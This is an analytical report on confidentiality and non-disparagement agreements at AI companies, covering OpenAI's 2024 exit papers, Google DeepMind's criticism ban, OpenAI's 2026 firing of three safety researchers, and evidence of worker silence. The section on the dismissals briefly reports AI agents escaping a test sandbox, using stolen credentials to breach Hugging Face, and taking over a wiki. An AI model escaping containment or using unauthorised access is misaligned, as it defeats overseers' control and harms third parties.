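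On Saturday Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized on X. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", but acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote, and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" as head of OpenAI. He said the company was already changing the papers. In a message leaked to Vox, Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

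On Wednesday 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting. Vox published the documents the same day. OpenAI responded with a fuller statement promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

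OpenAI sent the memo to former staff on Thursday 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes its main assurance, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed. CNBC, which also saw the memo, reports that OpenAI conceded in it that departing staff "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their units.

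### What the executives had signed

The Aestas agreement is dated 10 April 2023. Vox found three signatures on its last page, all Altman's. OpenAI did not directly answer when Piper asked how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge.

Altman's signatures prove that he approved a contract under which employees who left without signing a release lost their units, but not that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers prepare. He may have known that the contract had some rule about releases without knowing that the human resources department was using it to extract promises of silence. It is harder to believe that Kwon did not know, because the exit letter he signed is short and states the threat in one plain sentence. Lightcap signed the release, which stated that the employee would receive only her existing units.

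Someone at OpenAI also changed tactics when a departing employee hired a lawyer, which suggests that the staff handling exits understood how the pressure worked. Piper could not find out who had authorised the second threat.

The question of what Altman knew about the agreements came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to accept a brief from them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). One of them, researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had learned of the non-disparagement clause only in 2024, according to Futurism. The Decoder reports that he based his accusation on Altman's having denied knowing about the agreements before documents with Altman's signature came to light.

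Markov's declaration is evidence of how at least one employee took the episode, but this part of it relies on the documents Vox had already published. He was working for Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he made it, but he told Fortune that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. The judge later rejected the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage.

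### A threat that OpenAI says it never carried out

OpenAI's main defence is that it never took back anyone's vested equity. Neither Piper nor CNBC found a case in which it had.

Outsiders can learn little from the absence of cancellations about how free former employees felt, because a successful threat would also result in none. If every departing employee signs within 60 days, the company never has any units to cancel. Vox reports that most former employees gave in under the pressure.

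The stronger part of OpenAI's defence is its claim that it also left alone the units of leavers who did not sign. If this is true, OpenAI chose not to enforce its own agreement, under which those units would have gone to zero, and that counts in its favour. But employees who hesitated had no way to know this. OpenAI had told them by letter that they must sign to keep their units, and had repeated the warning to some of them by email. If it never intended to cancel any units, it could have told them so before a journalist asked.

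OpenAI's first denials also did not address its power to bar people from selling their equity. When Piper asked about it, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". But the amount they could sell was often lower. CNBC found at least two tender offers in which former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million.

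Money did not influence every signatory, however. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later led METR, an outside group that tests developers' models, signed the release. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the days after the memo, she recalled that it had almost certainly never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She sold all of it in 2023. She had also assumed that the clause could not possibly cover true and reasonable criticism. She thought signing still had some effect on her because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements.

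Her account is one person's recollection, and leaving without any argument may have felt different from leaving after asking for more time. The emails in Vox's documents went to people who were hesitating. Those people were the most likely to have felt the threat, and probably also the most likely to have had something critical to say.

### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

The May memo settled whether OpenAI would cancel units but not whether holders could sell them. Late that month a former employee asked OpenAI in writing whether it would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances", and had received no answer when CNBC reported on the matter on 11 June. Another employee, who resigned in early June, wrote to Altman on an internal channel that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken".

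OpenAI gave way on most of this later in June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The table shows the terms after both rounds of changes.

| Term | Position by the end of June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units of leavers who do not sign | OpenAI promised never to do it |
| Non-disparagement clause | Removed from standard exit papers; most former staff released, but not those with mutual clauses |
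| Lower sale limits for former staff | Replaced by one limit for everybody, including people who had joined competitors |
| Priority in a tender offer with too few buyers | Current staff still come first |
| Forced buy-out at fair market value | OpenAI promised not to enforce it and to rewrite its documents |
| Secrecy about the agreement's terms | Dropped for some former staff, apparently still binding on others |
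| Release of claims | Dropped for some former staff, still binding on others |
| Confidentiality about OpenAI's work | Unchanged |

Some entries are vague because OpenAI did not send everyone the same message. It told some former employees that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which appears to cover the whole document. Barnes's message released her only from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on recruiting OpenAI's staff, so her promise not to sue remained in force.

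So did the secrecy clause, at least on paper. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a message that also released him from only those two promises. He wanted to announce that he was free, then noticed that he still had a duty not to reveal that he had ever been bound. He wrote to the staff department for permission and spoke only after getting it.

The *Canaries* post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, although its list was incomplete and several people on it replied that they had never signed one. Only five had publicly reported being released. The post asked everyone who was free to speak to say so, so that the silence of the rest would be stronger evidence that they were still bound. But Schlatter had stayed silent for a time even though he was free to criticise OpenAI, so silence alone did not show that a person was still under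 the ban.

Barnes also noted that the parties could change the release's terms only in a document they had both signed, but she had received what she called an informal email. A cautious person might therefore still have wanted a signed document, although OpenAI would probably find it very hard to sue someone for criticism after its public promises. Barnes thought a suit over reasonable safety criticism would be against the company's own interests anyway.

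The exception for mutual clauses is fairly narrow because it does not cover the standard 2024 release, which was one-sided. Mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee, are normally negotiated individually. Senior people are more likely to have the lawyers and leverage to do this, so the exception may have kept the ban on disparagement in place for some of those who knew most. OpenAI's statement did not include the names or number of people still bound by mutual clauses. The company could have released them while keeping its own promise not to disparage them.

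Some evidence suggests that the new sale rules took effect. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees were each due to sell up to $10 million in units to the Japanese investor SoftBank, five times the old cap for former employees, as Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*. But the figures do not separate former staff who had signed exit agreements or criticised the company from those who had not.

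The duty of confidentiality did not change. Employees accept it in a separate agreement when they join, and the exit release repeats it, with examples of proprietary information ranging from trade secrets to "policies", "practices" and "philosophies". Under the release, a former employee needs the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of this information. Barnes pointed out that this duty prohibits criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so the memo allowed former staff to criticise OpenAI only on the basis of public facts.

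## Staff contracts since 2024: Google DeepMind's ban on criticism and OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI's promises in 2024 ended most of its ban on criticism but left the duty of confidentiality unchanged. Both kinds of restriction led to disputes in the autumn of 2026. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, protested against contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, including one who had been its technical contact for an outside evaluator.

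### A promise made on joining

The Washington Post reported the DeepMind clause on 3 November 2026. Its journalists had read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The clause bans public criticism of Google. It still applies after the employee leaves and has no expiry date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Some staff in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, have contracts with such a clause, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that their number is not public. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had recently removed the lifelong term from the contract for new staff, which supports the Post's report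 despite its few sources.

Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many employees accepted the DeepMind clause as a condition of getting the job. OpenAI had demanded a promise not to criticize the company when employees left, and backed it with a threat to their equity. Google is not known to have tied its clause to equity, so the main risk for a former employee who breaks it is a lawsuit.

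The timing affects what a person can weigh before signing. Daniel Kokotajlo knew in April 2024 what he wanted to say about OpenAI and roughly what it would cost him to stay free to say it. Someone starting a job knows neither. She can't predict which of the company's decisions she will object to, and she has a strong reason not to begin by arguing over a clause that looks standard.

An employee may also forget the clause. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reports that after one former colleague publicly defied it, DeepMind employees checked their own contracts and found similar terms. The clause can hardly have silenced anyone who did not remember signing it, and the publicity may have made some of them more careful for a time. Others already knew about the clause. On 21 October, two weeks before the Post's article, the machine-learning researcher Andreas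 Kirsch wrote on X that staff were afraid to discuss AI safety and military uses because their contracts prohibited criticism.

One of the Post's two sources said dozens of people had joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised the clause openly, and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. The clause had not stopped them from complaining inside the company, but they objected that it could stop them from warning the public. "The public wants to know and deserves to know," one of the two sources told the Post, adding that people often had no other way of learning about harms.

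### Sofia Liguori's decision to speak

The former colleague was Sofia Liguori, a 32-year-old Italian research engineer who joined DeepMind in London in May 2023. She worked on a team that looks for socially useful applications of AI, and her own project aimed to move electricity through the grid with less waste. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that when Liguori joined she knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus, the contract that later turned her against the company, so she could not have judged then how much being free to criticise the company would matter to her.

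Nimbus is a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Training materials leaked to The Intercept in 2022 indicated that the Israeli defence ministry could use Google's full set of cloud AI tools, including face detection and object tracking.

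Liguori learned more about the contract while she was on maternity leave. When she returned to work in August 2025, she wrote to urge her team to act and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. By her account, links containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against "aggressive language".

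In April 2026 Liguori and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, against a partnership with the Pentagon. Google signed a classified contract anyway, which lets the US military use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped work the day after the announcement, using up sick leave and holiday. She resigned on 20 October with a letter that urged her colleagues to "stay human". She wrote that in "a fantasy world" AI could help decarbonise power grids and protect ecosystems, but that the present race to deploy AI agents would do harm.

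She published the letter and spoke to the BBC, The Intercept and several other outlets. She told the BBC that in principle she was barred from criticising Google for life, but had decided to do it anyway. The risk of dismissal had not deterred her as an employee, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". A dismissed engineer loses a salary but can look for another job, whereas one sued by a company worth about $3.5 trillion may spend years and a great deal of money on her defence, even if she wins.

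Most of what Liguori criticised was already public. Journalists had been publishing leaked documents on Nimbus since 2022 and had reported the Pentagon contract within a day or so, and she had worked on neither. A confidentiality duty would therefore have covered little of her case against Google, perhaps only the refused meeting and the vanished links, while the ban on criticism covered nearly all of it. By breaking the ban, she showed the public that an employee found the facts serious enough to resign over.

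Liguori told Ette Media that people should distinguish between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". So far she seems to have been right about Google, which responded to her criticism by promising not to enforce the clause. But she could not have known it would do so when she first spoke, and her case may not be a good guide to anyone else's. Suing a new mother who had resigned over a war would have been bad publicity for Google. That risk would give less protection to a former employee whose technical complaint didn't interest journalists.

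### What Google changed

In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, and a spokesperson told the Post much the same. The spokesperson also pointed to internal channels for reporting concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson's statement: "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

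Liguori's account of the refused meeting fits badly with that statement. But it is one person's account, and Google may consider a military contract a separate subject from the safety of its models. Many of Google's critics would reject that distinction, so they have reason to doubt that an internal channel is enough.

Breese's article credits Liguori with helping to force a U-turn. It is plausible that she influenced the executive's announcement, which came two weeks after she resigned, but less certain that she influenced the contracts. Google said only that it had "recently" changed the terms for new staff, which could have been before or after her resignation, and it presented non-enforcement as its existing practice rather than a concession.

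Google removed only the part of the non-disparagement clause that applied after employment ended. Nothing suggests that it relaxed the duty to keep company information secret. Some coverage implies a larger change, such as the A.V. Club's description of Google removing "the NDA" from new contracts.

The new terms also appear to keep the ban on criticism during employment. Four groups of DeepMind staff are now in different positions:

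| Who | Does the contract forbid public criticism? | Has Google promised not to enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the old clause, still employed | Yes | Not while they work there |
| Signed the old clause, has left | Yes, for life | Yes |
| Hired on the new terms, still employed | Apparently yes | Not while they work there |
| Hired on the new terms, has left | No | No promise needed |

Employers commonly expect current staff not to attack them in public, and many people would find that reasonable on most subjects. But current staff have the newest information. If a DeepMind researcher believes a model due for release next month is unsafe, then under Google's promise, she can say so in public only after she resigns, and by then the model may be out.

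### Why staff want the clause deleted

International Business Times reports that employees want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts because they consider the executives' assurances too uncertain to rely on. There is still reason to delete the clause even if Google will not enforce it, and a hypothetical case helps to explain why.

If an engineer who signed the old contract in 2023 left in 2027 and a year later published an article calling Google's safety testing careless, she would be breaking her contract and relying on Google not to enforce it. If Google had deleted the clause, she would be breaking no promise, and a lawyer could confirm this by reading her contract. With the clause still in place, she would want to know before publishing exactly what the executive promised in 2026, whether it covered an article like hers, and whether the people then running the company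 considered themselves bound by it. She might have no copy of the promise. If she had left in 2025, before it was made, she might have heard about it only from the news.

English courts can stop a company from going back on a promise that somebody has relied on, so she would have a respectable defence. But she would have to make it in a lawsuit, which she wanted to avoid. Google could also cause her trouble without suing, because a letter from its lawyers quoting the clause might make a newspaper hesitate to publish her article.

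Some people also keep agreements because they gave their word. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's release, said she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. Under Google's announcement, someone like her would not be punished for breaking her agreement, but she would still be breaking it unless Google released her from it.

Google would lose little by lifting the clause's restriction on former employees. It could send each current and former employee a signed letter releasing them from the clause after employment, and still keep the ban for current staff if it insisted. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause against people who leave, it gains nothing from keeping that part except whatever silence the wording produces. One of the Post's sources concluded more harshly that "if it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may be unfair as an explanation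 of the clause's origin, because companies reuse old templates without much thought. But it becomes more plausible as a reason for keeping the clause the longer Google leaves the wording in place after its own staff have asked for its removal.

Spider's Web rightly objects that an employee who criticises her company is not an impartial judge. She may misread a risk, lack the business context or disagree with the company's aims. That is a good reason for journalists to check what she tells them, but it does little to justify a clause that also forbids accurate warnings, since a company can already sue for defamation over false ones.

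### Anthropic's earlier clauses

In the summer of 2024, after the dispute at OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the online forum LessWrong that his company, the developer of Claude, had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and had begun removing them from its standard agreements in June. He added that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

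Like Google, Anthropic made a promise about its old contracts instead of deleting the terms. Its promise was narrower than Google's because it covered only safety concerns, but Anthropic was more generous in letting signatories reveal that they had signed.

In October 2024 Anthropic made a similar commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety measures. It promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that the clause existed. A published policy is firmer than a forum comment because outsiders can hold the company to the text, though the company can revise it. The wording still allowed clauses that forbid other criticism. If an Anthropic engineer with such a clause had resigned over a military contract, as Liguori did at Google, her freedom to explain why might have depended on whether the company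 counted military use as a safety concern.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI was about information. It began in July 2026, when some of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find information they needed for a task. OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three have an interest in the subject because they say they help AI whistleblowers speak out.

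OpenAI then gave two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), critics thought this was too little. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed, among other things, to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

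Two days after the signing, by Koch's count, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

In OpenAI's first public statement, on 1 October, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. About a week later, the researchers replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and Korbak and Balesni also posted on X. OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had dismissed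 the three for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The two accounts compare as follows:

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What they did | Broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" | Do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs" |
| Why they lost their jobs | Lost trust; the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni: because they put safety above the company's near-term interests |
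| Contact with evaluators | Has not publicly named the outside organisation | Korbak: was told that the reason was how he communicated with METR |
| Care taken | Says they worked outside established procedures | Balesni: removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang: reported a mistake within minutes |

Wang's case differs from the other two. According to Koch, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an error by OpenAI's IT department, and had promptly reported it. Her account involves no outsider. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The word "accessing" would fit Wang's account, so the company may have been describing several separate events in one sentence. Neither side has said that all three sent secrets to METR.

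Balesni had been working with OpenAI's senior executives and board while negotiating a commitment between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If his account is accurate, it conflicts with OpenAI's insistence that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. But a manager could have meant that he said too much about confidential matters, and Balesni may have understood that he talked to such groups too often.

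Korbak's account and OpenAI's can also both be true. His job was to talk to METR, and he may have done it in a way that broke a rule. He could have used an unapproved channel, which would be a procedural matter, or sent a document outside the investigation's scope, which could be a serious breach depending on the document. Or he could have told METR frankly what he thought of OpenAI's explanation, in which case OpenAI punished him for candour towards an investigator it had invited in. Korbak says the company gave him no further details.

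Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned how OpenAI's computer systems are built and connected. A company has good reason to guard such information closely because it could help an attacker, and OpenAI's own agents had just broken into another firm. Someone investigating how agents escaped from a test might need some of the same information. But Nolan says it is not clear whether what the researchers allegedly shared had anything to do with those incidents.

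By mid-October OpenAI had not said publicly what information each of the three researchers had shared, who had received it or which rule each had broken. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, said that he had no firm opinion because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom, and he doubted that the law protected disclosures to private safety groups.

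Koch and his co-authors see the dismissals as part of a longer record. They note that OpenAI kept quiet about at least one other incident, its agents' takeover of a German wiki, until outside investigators found it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for such disclosures. This record is a reason to want evaluators to have well-informed contacts inside the company. It is weak evidence about why these three people lost their jobs, because employees of a company that is slow to admit its failures can still break a sensible rule.

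### The position of an evaluator's contact

The researchers were free to criticise OpenAI, and they published a letter accusing it of putting its own interests first. A former employee bound by the old exit agreement could not safely have done this. But it was harder for them to defend themselves. Korbak might have to repeat what he told METR to persuade the public that it was harmless or necessary, and if it was confidential, repeating it would be the same offence OpenAI accused him of. OpenAI is under a similar constraint, with better reason, because it can't publish a document to prove that it was dangerous. METR could perhaps settle some of the facts, but evaluators are also bound by confidentiality terms.

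Most employees can avoid this danger by telling outsiders nothing, but the person who deals with an evaluator has to share information to do the job. Suppose an evaluator has six days to find out how a group of agents left a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. On the third day she asks the developer's contact how the sandbox was connected to the internet. He has a diagram that would answer her question, but it also shows parts of the network that had nothing to do with the escape.

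He can ask for permission and perhaps lose two of the three remaining days. He can remove the parts that seem irrelevant and send her the rest. Or he can tell her he can't answer, which will leave a gap in her report.

Many sensible people would send the edited diagram, which is close to what Balesni says he did with his own material. Removing sensitive details shows care, but it also means the employee decides which details are sensitive, and this may be what a company means by working "outside established procedures". Outsiders can't say whether Balesni exceeded his authority without knowing the procedures. Colleagues at OpenAI may know the written policy, but unless the company has told them more than it told the public, they don't know which act it considered a violation.

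The uncertainty pushes them to share less. A contact who shares too much may lose his job, as Korbak did, but if he shares too little, the evaluator probably won't find out and his employer has no reason to complain. After the dismissals, a cautious contact would ask permission more often and answer fewer questions on his own authority, even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their departure had already made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They did not measure this effect, and because they had just lost their jobs, they were not neutral observers of the mood there.

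What Altman called "employee-like access" could relieve the contact of some of this responsibility. If an evaluator can open the relevant systems herself, the developer has to decide in advance, presumably in writing, what she may see. The contact then explains the diagram instead of deciding whether to send it. When an evaluator has six days of access through a go-between, one employee working against a deadline has to make many of those decisions, and he risks his job if a manager later disagrees with him.

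More people will soon have the job of answering outside evaluators' questions. Anthropic said in September that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models, and the White House accord commits other developers to similar arrangements. Anyone offered this job would do well to ask first for a written list of what they may share and the name of a manager who can quickly approve sharing anything else.

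## How much silence the agreements cause

OpenAI's three dismissed researchers feared a chilling effect among their colleagues. Lawyers use this term when people keep quiet about matters they could lawfully discuss because they fear the consequences. The effect is hard to measure because the people it affects are the least likely to answer questions about it. A simple model of the decision to speak helps to show what would count as evidence of it.

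### The arithmetic of speaking up

A person stays silent when

p × L > v

Here p is her perceived chance of being punished, L is her loss if she is punished, and v is the value she places on speaking, whether for her conscience, her reputation or relief. Suppose two hypothetical people both want to warn the public about a developer's rule on medical answers. One is a former employee with $2 million in equity that the company could cancel. The other is a rater who earns $1,000 a month through a single account and would need six months to replace that income.

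| | Former employee | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if punished (L) | $2,000,000 | $6,000 |
| Perceived chance of punishment (p) | 5% | 10% |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $100,000 | $600 |
| What speaking is worth to her (v) | $20,000 | $200 |
| She speaks only if she puts the chance below | 1% | about 3% |

Both stay silent. The rater has far less money at risk, but she thinks punishment likelier, since a vendor can simply close her account.

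The expected loss probably understates the deterrent, because losing most of what you own is disproportionately painful. Suppose the equity makes up 85% of the employee's wealth, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated his did for his family. If a given percentage loss hurts equally at any level of wealth, as economists often assume, a 5% risk of losing the equity is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $213,000, more than twice the expected loss in the table. Kokotajlo refused to sign anyway, so speaking must have been worth a great deal to him.

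The model uses the employee's perceived chance of punishment, so a clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it. A record of critics going unpunished would reassure her only if it were long. She would need to see roughly 300 people criticise the company unharmed before she could be fairly confident that her own risk was below 1%, because if the true chance were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 300 escaped punishment. The rater would need to see about 90, and neither record can build up if everyone waits for it before speaking.

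Sometimes remembering an NDA is enough to make a worker try to retract what she has said. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) recounts how Pariss Athena described on a podcast the racism she had experienced at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down, because she had remembered signing an NDA as an intern and feared legal trouble.

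An employee who speaks bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If 500,000 users would each gain $5 from knowing about the medical rule, the warning is worth $2.5 million to them. That is more than the employee's entire stake, but she still does better by keeping quiet. The users could pay her to speak, but they can't offer to pay for information they don't know exists. Sockin and his co-authors add that outsiders who would want the information have no part in negotiating the NDA.

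The model leaves out the harm silence does to the person who keeps it. Onyango, a Kenyan data labeller whose employer did work for Meta and OpenAI, said he could tell his family nothing because of his NDA: "I have kept everything bottled inside of me." Survivors of harassment and assault whose settlements had required secrecy described isolation and difficulty finding work to researchers at the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026). Speaking would bring people like these some relief, so their continued silence suggests that they see the risk as considerable.

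### The workers who declined to talk

Onyango spoke to Equidem, a labour rights organisation that studied data labellers and content moderators between August and October 2024. Its report, *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. According to the summary *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, 42 of them worked for Meta's contractors, 24 for ByteDance's and 17 for OpenAI's.

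Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, report that 75 of the 105 workers approached in Colombia (71%) declined to speak, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya (62%). Local organisers and union leaders blamed NDAs. Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association described workers arriving "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". A former labeller in Colombia said people would not even say the word "NDA".

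Equidem's counts of refused interviews are among the few measures of silence in the industry, but they have no comparison group. Many people refuse to be interviewed by strangers about their jobs, whatever they have signed. To isolate the effect of NDAs, Equidem would have had to approach similar workers without them, perhaps in call centres in Bogotá and Nairobi. If half of those workers had also refused, the refusal rate among workers with NDAs would be 21 percentage points higher in Colombia and 12 in Kenya. If 70% had refused, NDAs would appear to explain almost none of the refusals. The claim that NDAs caused the silence also comes from organisers who campaign against such contracts, though they hear from frightened workers more often than anyone else.

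Some of the fear comes from something other than the NDA. The Data Labelers Association gained 800 members within a few months, and Kanyugi told WageIndicator, in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, that most keep their membership secret because they fear repercussions from the platforms. Joining an association discloses nothing about a client's project, so these members seem to fear losing their accounts, and would probably still fear it if vendors dropped their NDAs.

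Whether workers talk also depends on who asks. Milagros Miceli, whose project has data workers interview their colleagues, says in *Data Workers Inquiry* that these interviewers win trust immediately through shared experience. A worker who refused to speak to Equidem might have spoken to a colleague.

Workers who do talk may leave out the most useful detail. AFP (2025) interviewed a worker named Fuentes, who said an employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work. An NDA prevented her from naming the employer. Equidem would count her as someone who spoke, but other workers reading her story could not use it to avoid the company.

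OpenAI said it had investigated the claims in Equidem's report and found no evidence to support them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The claims may have been wrong. But if the investigation relied on asking workers about their employer, fear could have kept them from confirming claims that were true.

### Developer staff who were free to speak

In May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from their ban on criticism, which offers a rough test of how much silence the agreements cause among developer staff. If the ban was causing silence, some who had kept quiet should have spoken after the release.

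Kelsey Piper of Vox wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the overwhelming majority of people who received OpenAI's email releasing them from non-disparagement agreements made no immediate public comment. She was confident that they really were free to speak, because about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier all told her that OpenAI had released them. Their silence didn't surprise her. Some probably had no complaint, and saying nothing about a release is different from withholding criticism. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every former employee who stays quiet does so because of an agreement.

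Beth Barnes, who had signed the release, gave other reasons in the same discussion. She said many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle, mainly because of confidentiality duties, the wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the companies' informal power. A company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. An insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, likewise expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." In the model, these losses remain after the company deletes the clause.

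*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The survey comes from a marketing agency and is weak evidence of how much silence confidentiality agreements cause. Even if its numbers are right, raising a concern with colleagues in a meeting would not normally breach an NDA, so the silence it reports reflects fear of harming a career more than fear of breaching a contract.

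Anonymity should make speaking easier by lowering the perceived chance of punishment. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, documented six cases of named insiders at AI and technology companies, some of which unfolded over years. It also found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is far outpacing public disclosure. The pattern fits the prediction about anonymity, but AIWI selected these 22 cases from more than 70, so the ratio of anonymous to named cases depends partly on which ones it selected.

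A legal victory may not make up for what a worker loses by speaking out. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

Companies can also make anonymity less safe. In one of the anonymous cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to staff's Slack messages, emails and documents, then used it to compare leaked news stories with internal records and work out who had seen the information. An employee who hears about this tool will raise her estimate of p even if it has never caught anybody.

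Better evidence may come from an anonymous survey on barriers to speaking up, which AIWI developed with Coventry University for staff at six large developers. Such research can meet resistance. AIWI told Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign to ask the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

### What reviewers wrote after three states narrowed NDAs

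The strongest evidence comes from outside AI, because there the law changed for some workers and not for others. Between January 2019 and January 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. California's law was the broadest, specifically naming non-disparagement agreements and applying to contracts already signed. New Jersey's covered only claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment. All three laws left trade secrets protected.

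Sockin, Sojourner and Starr used these laws to study reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers from one to five stars. Their working paper covers about 3.7 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021. They did not know which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used a separate survey of 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each industry. The estimates ranged from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

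A plain comparison of California with other states would have misled them, because the states passed other measures against harassment at about the same time. The economists therefore compared industries within each state. If NDAs had been holding back criticism, ratings in California should have fallen further in professional services than in construction once the law took effect. They then subtracted the change in the same gap in states without such a law, to remove national trends. In simplified form, they estimated

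change in rating = β × share of the industry's workers with NDAs

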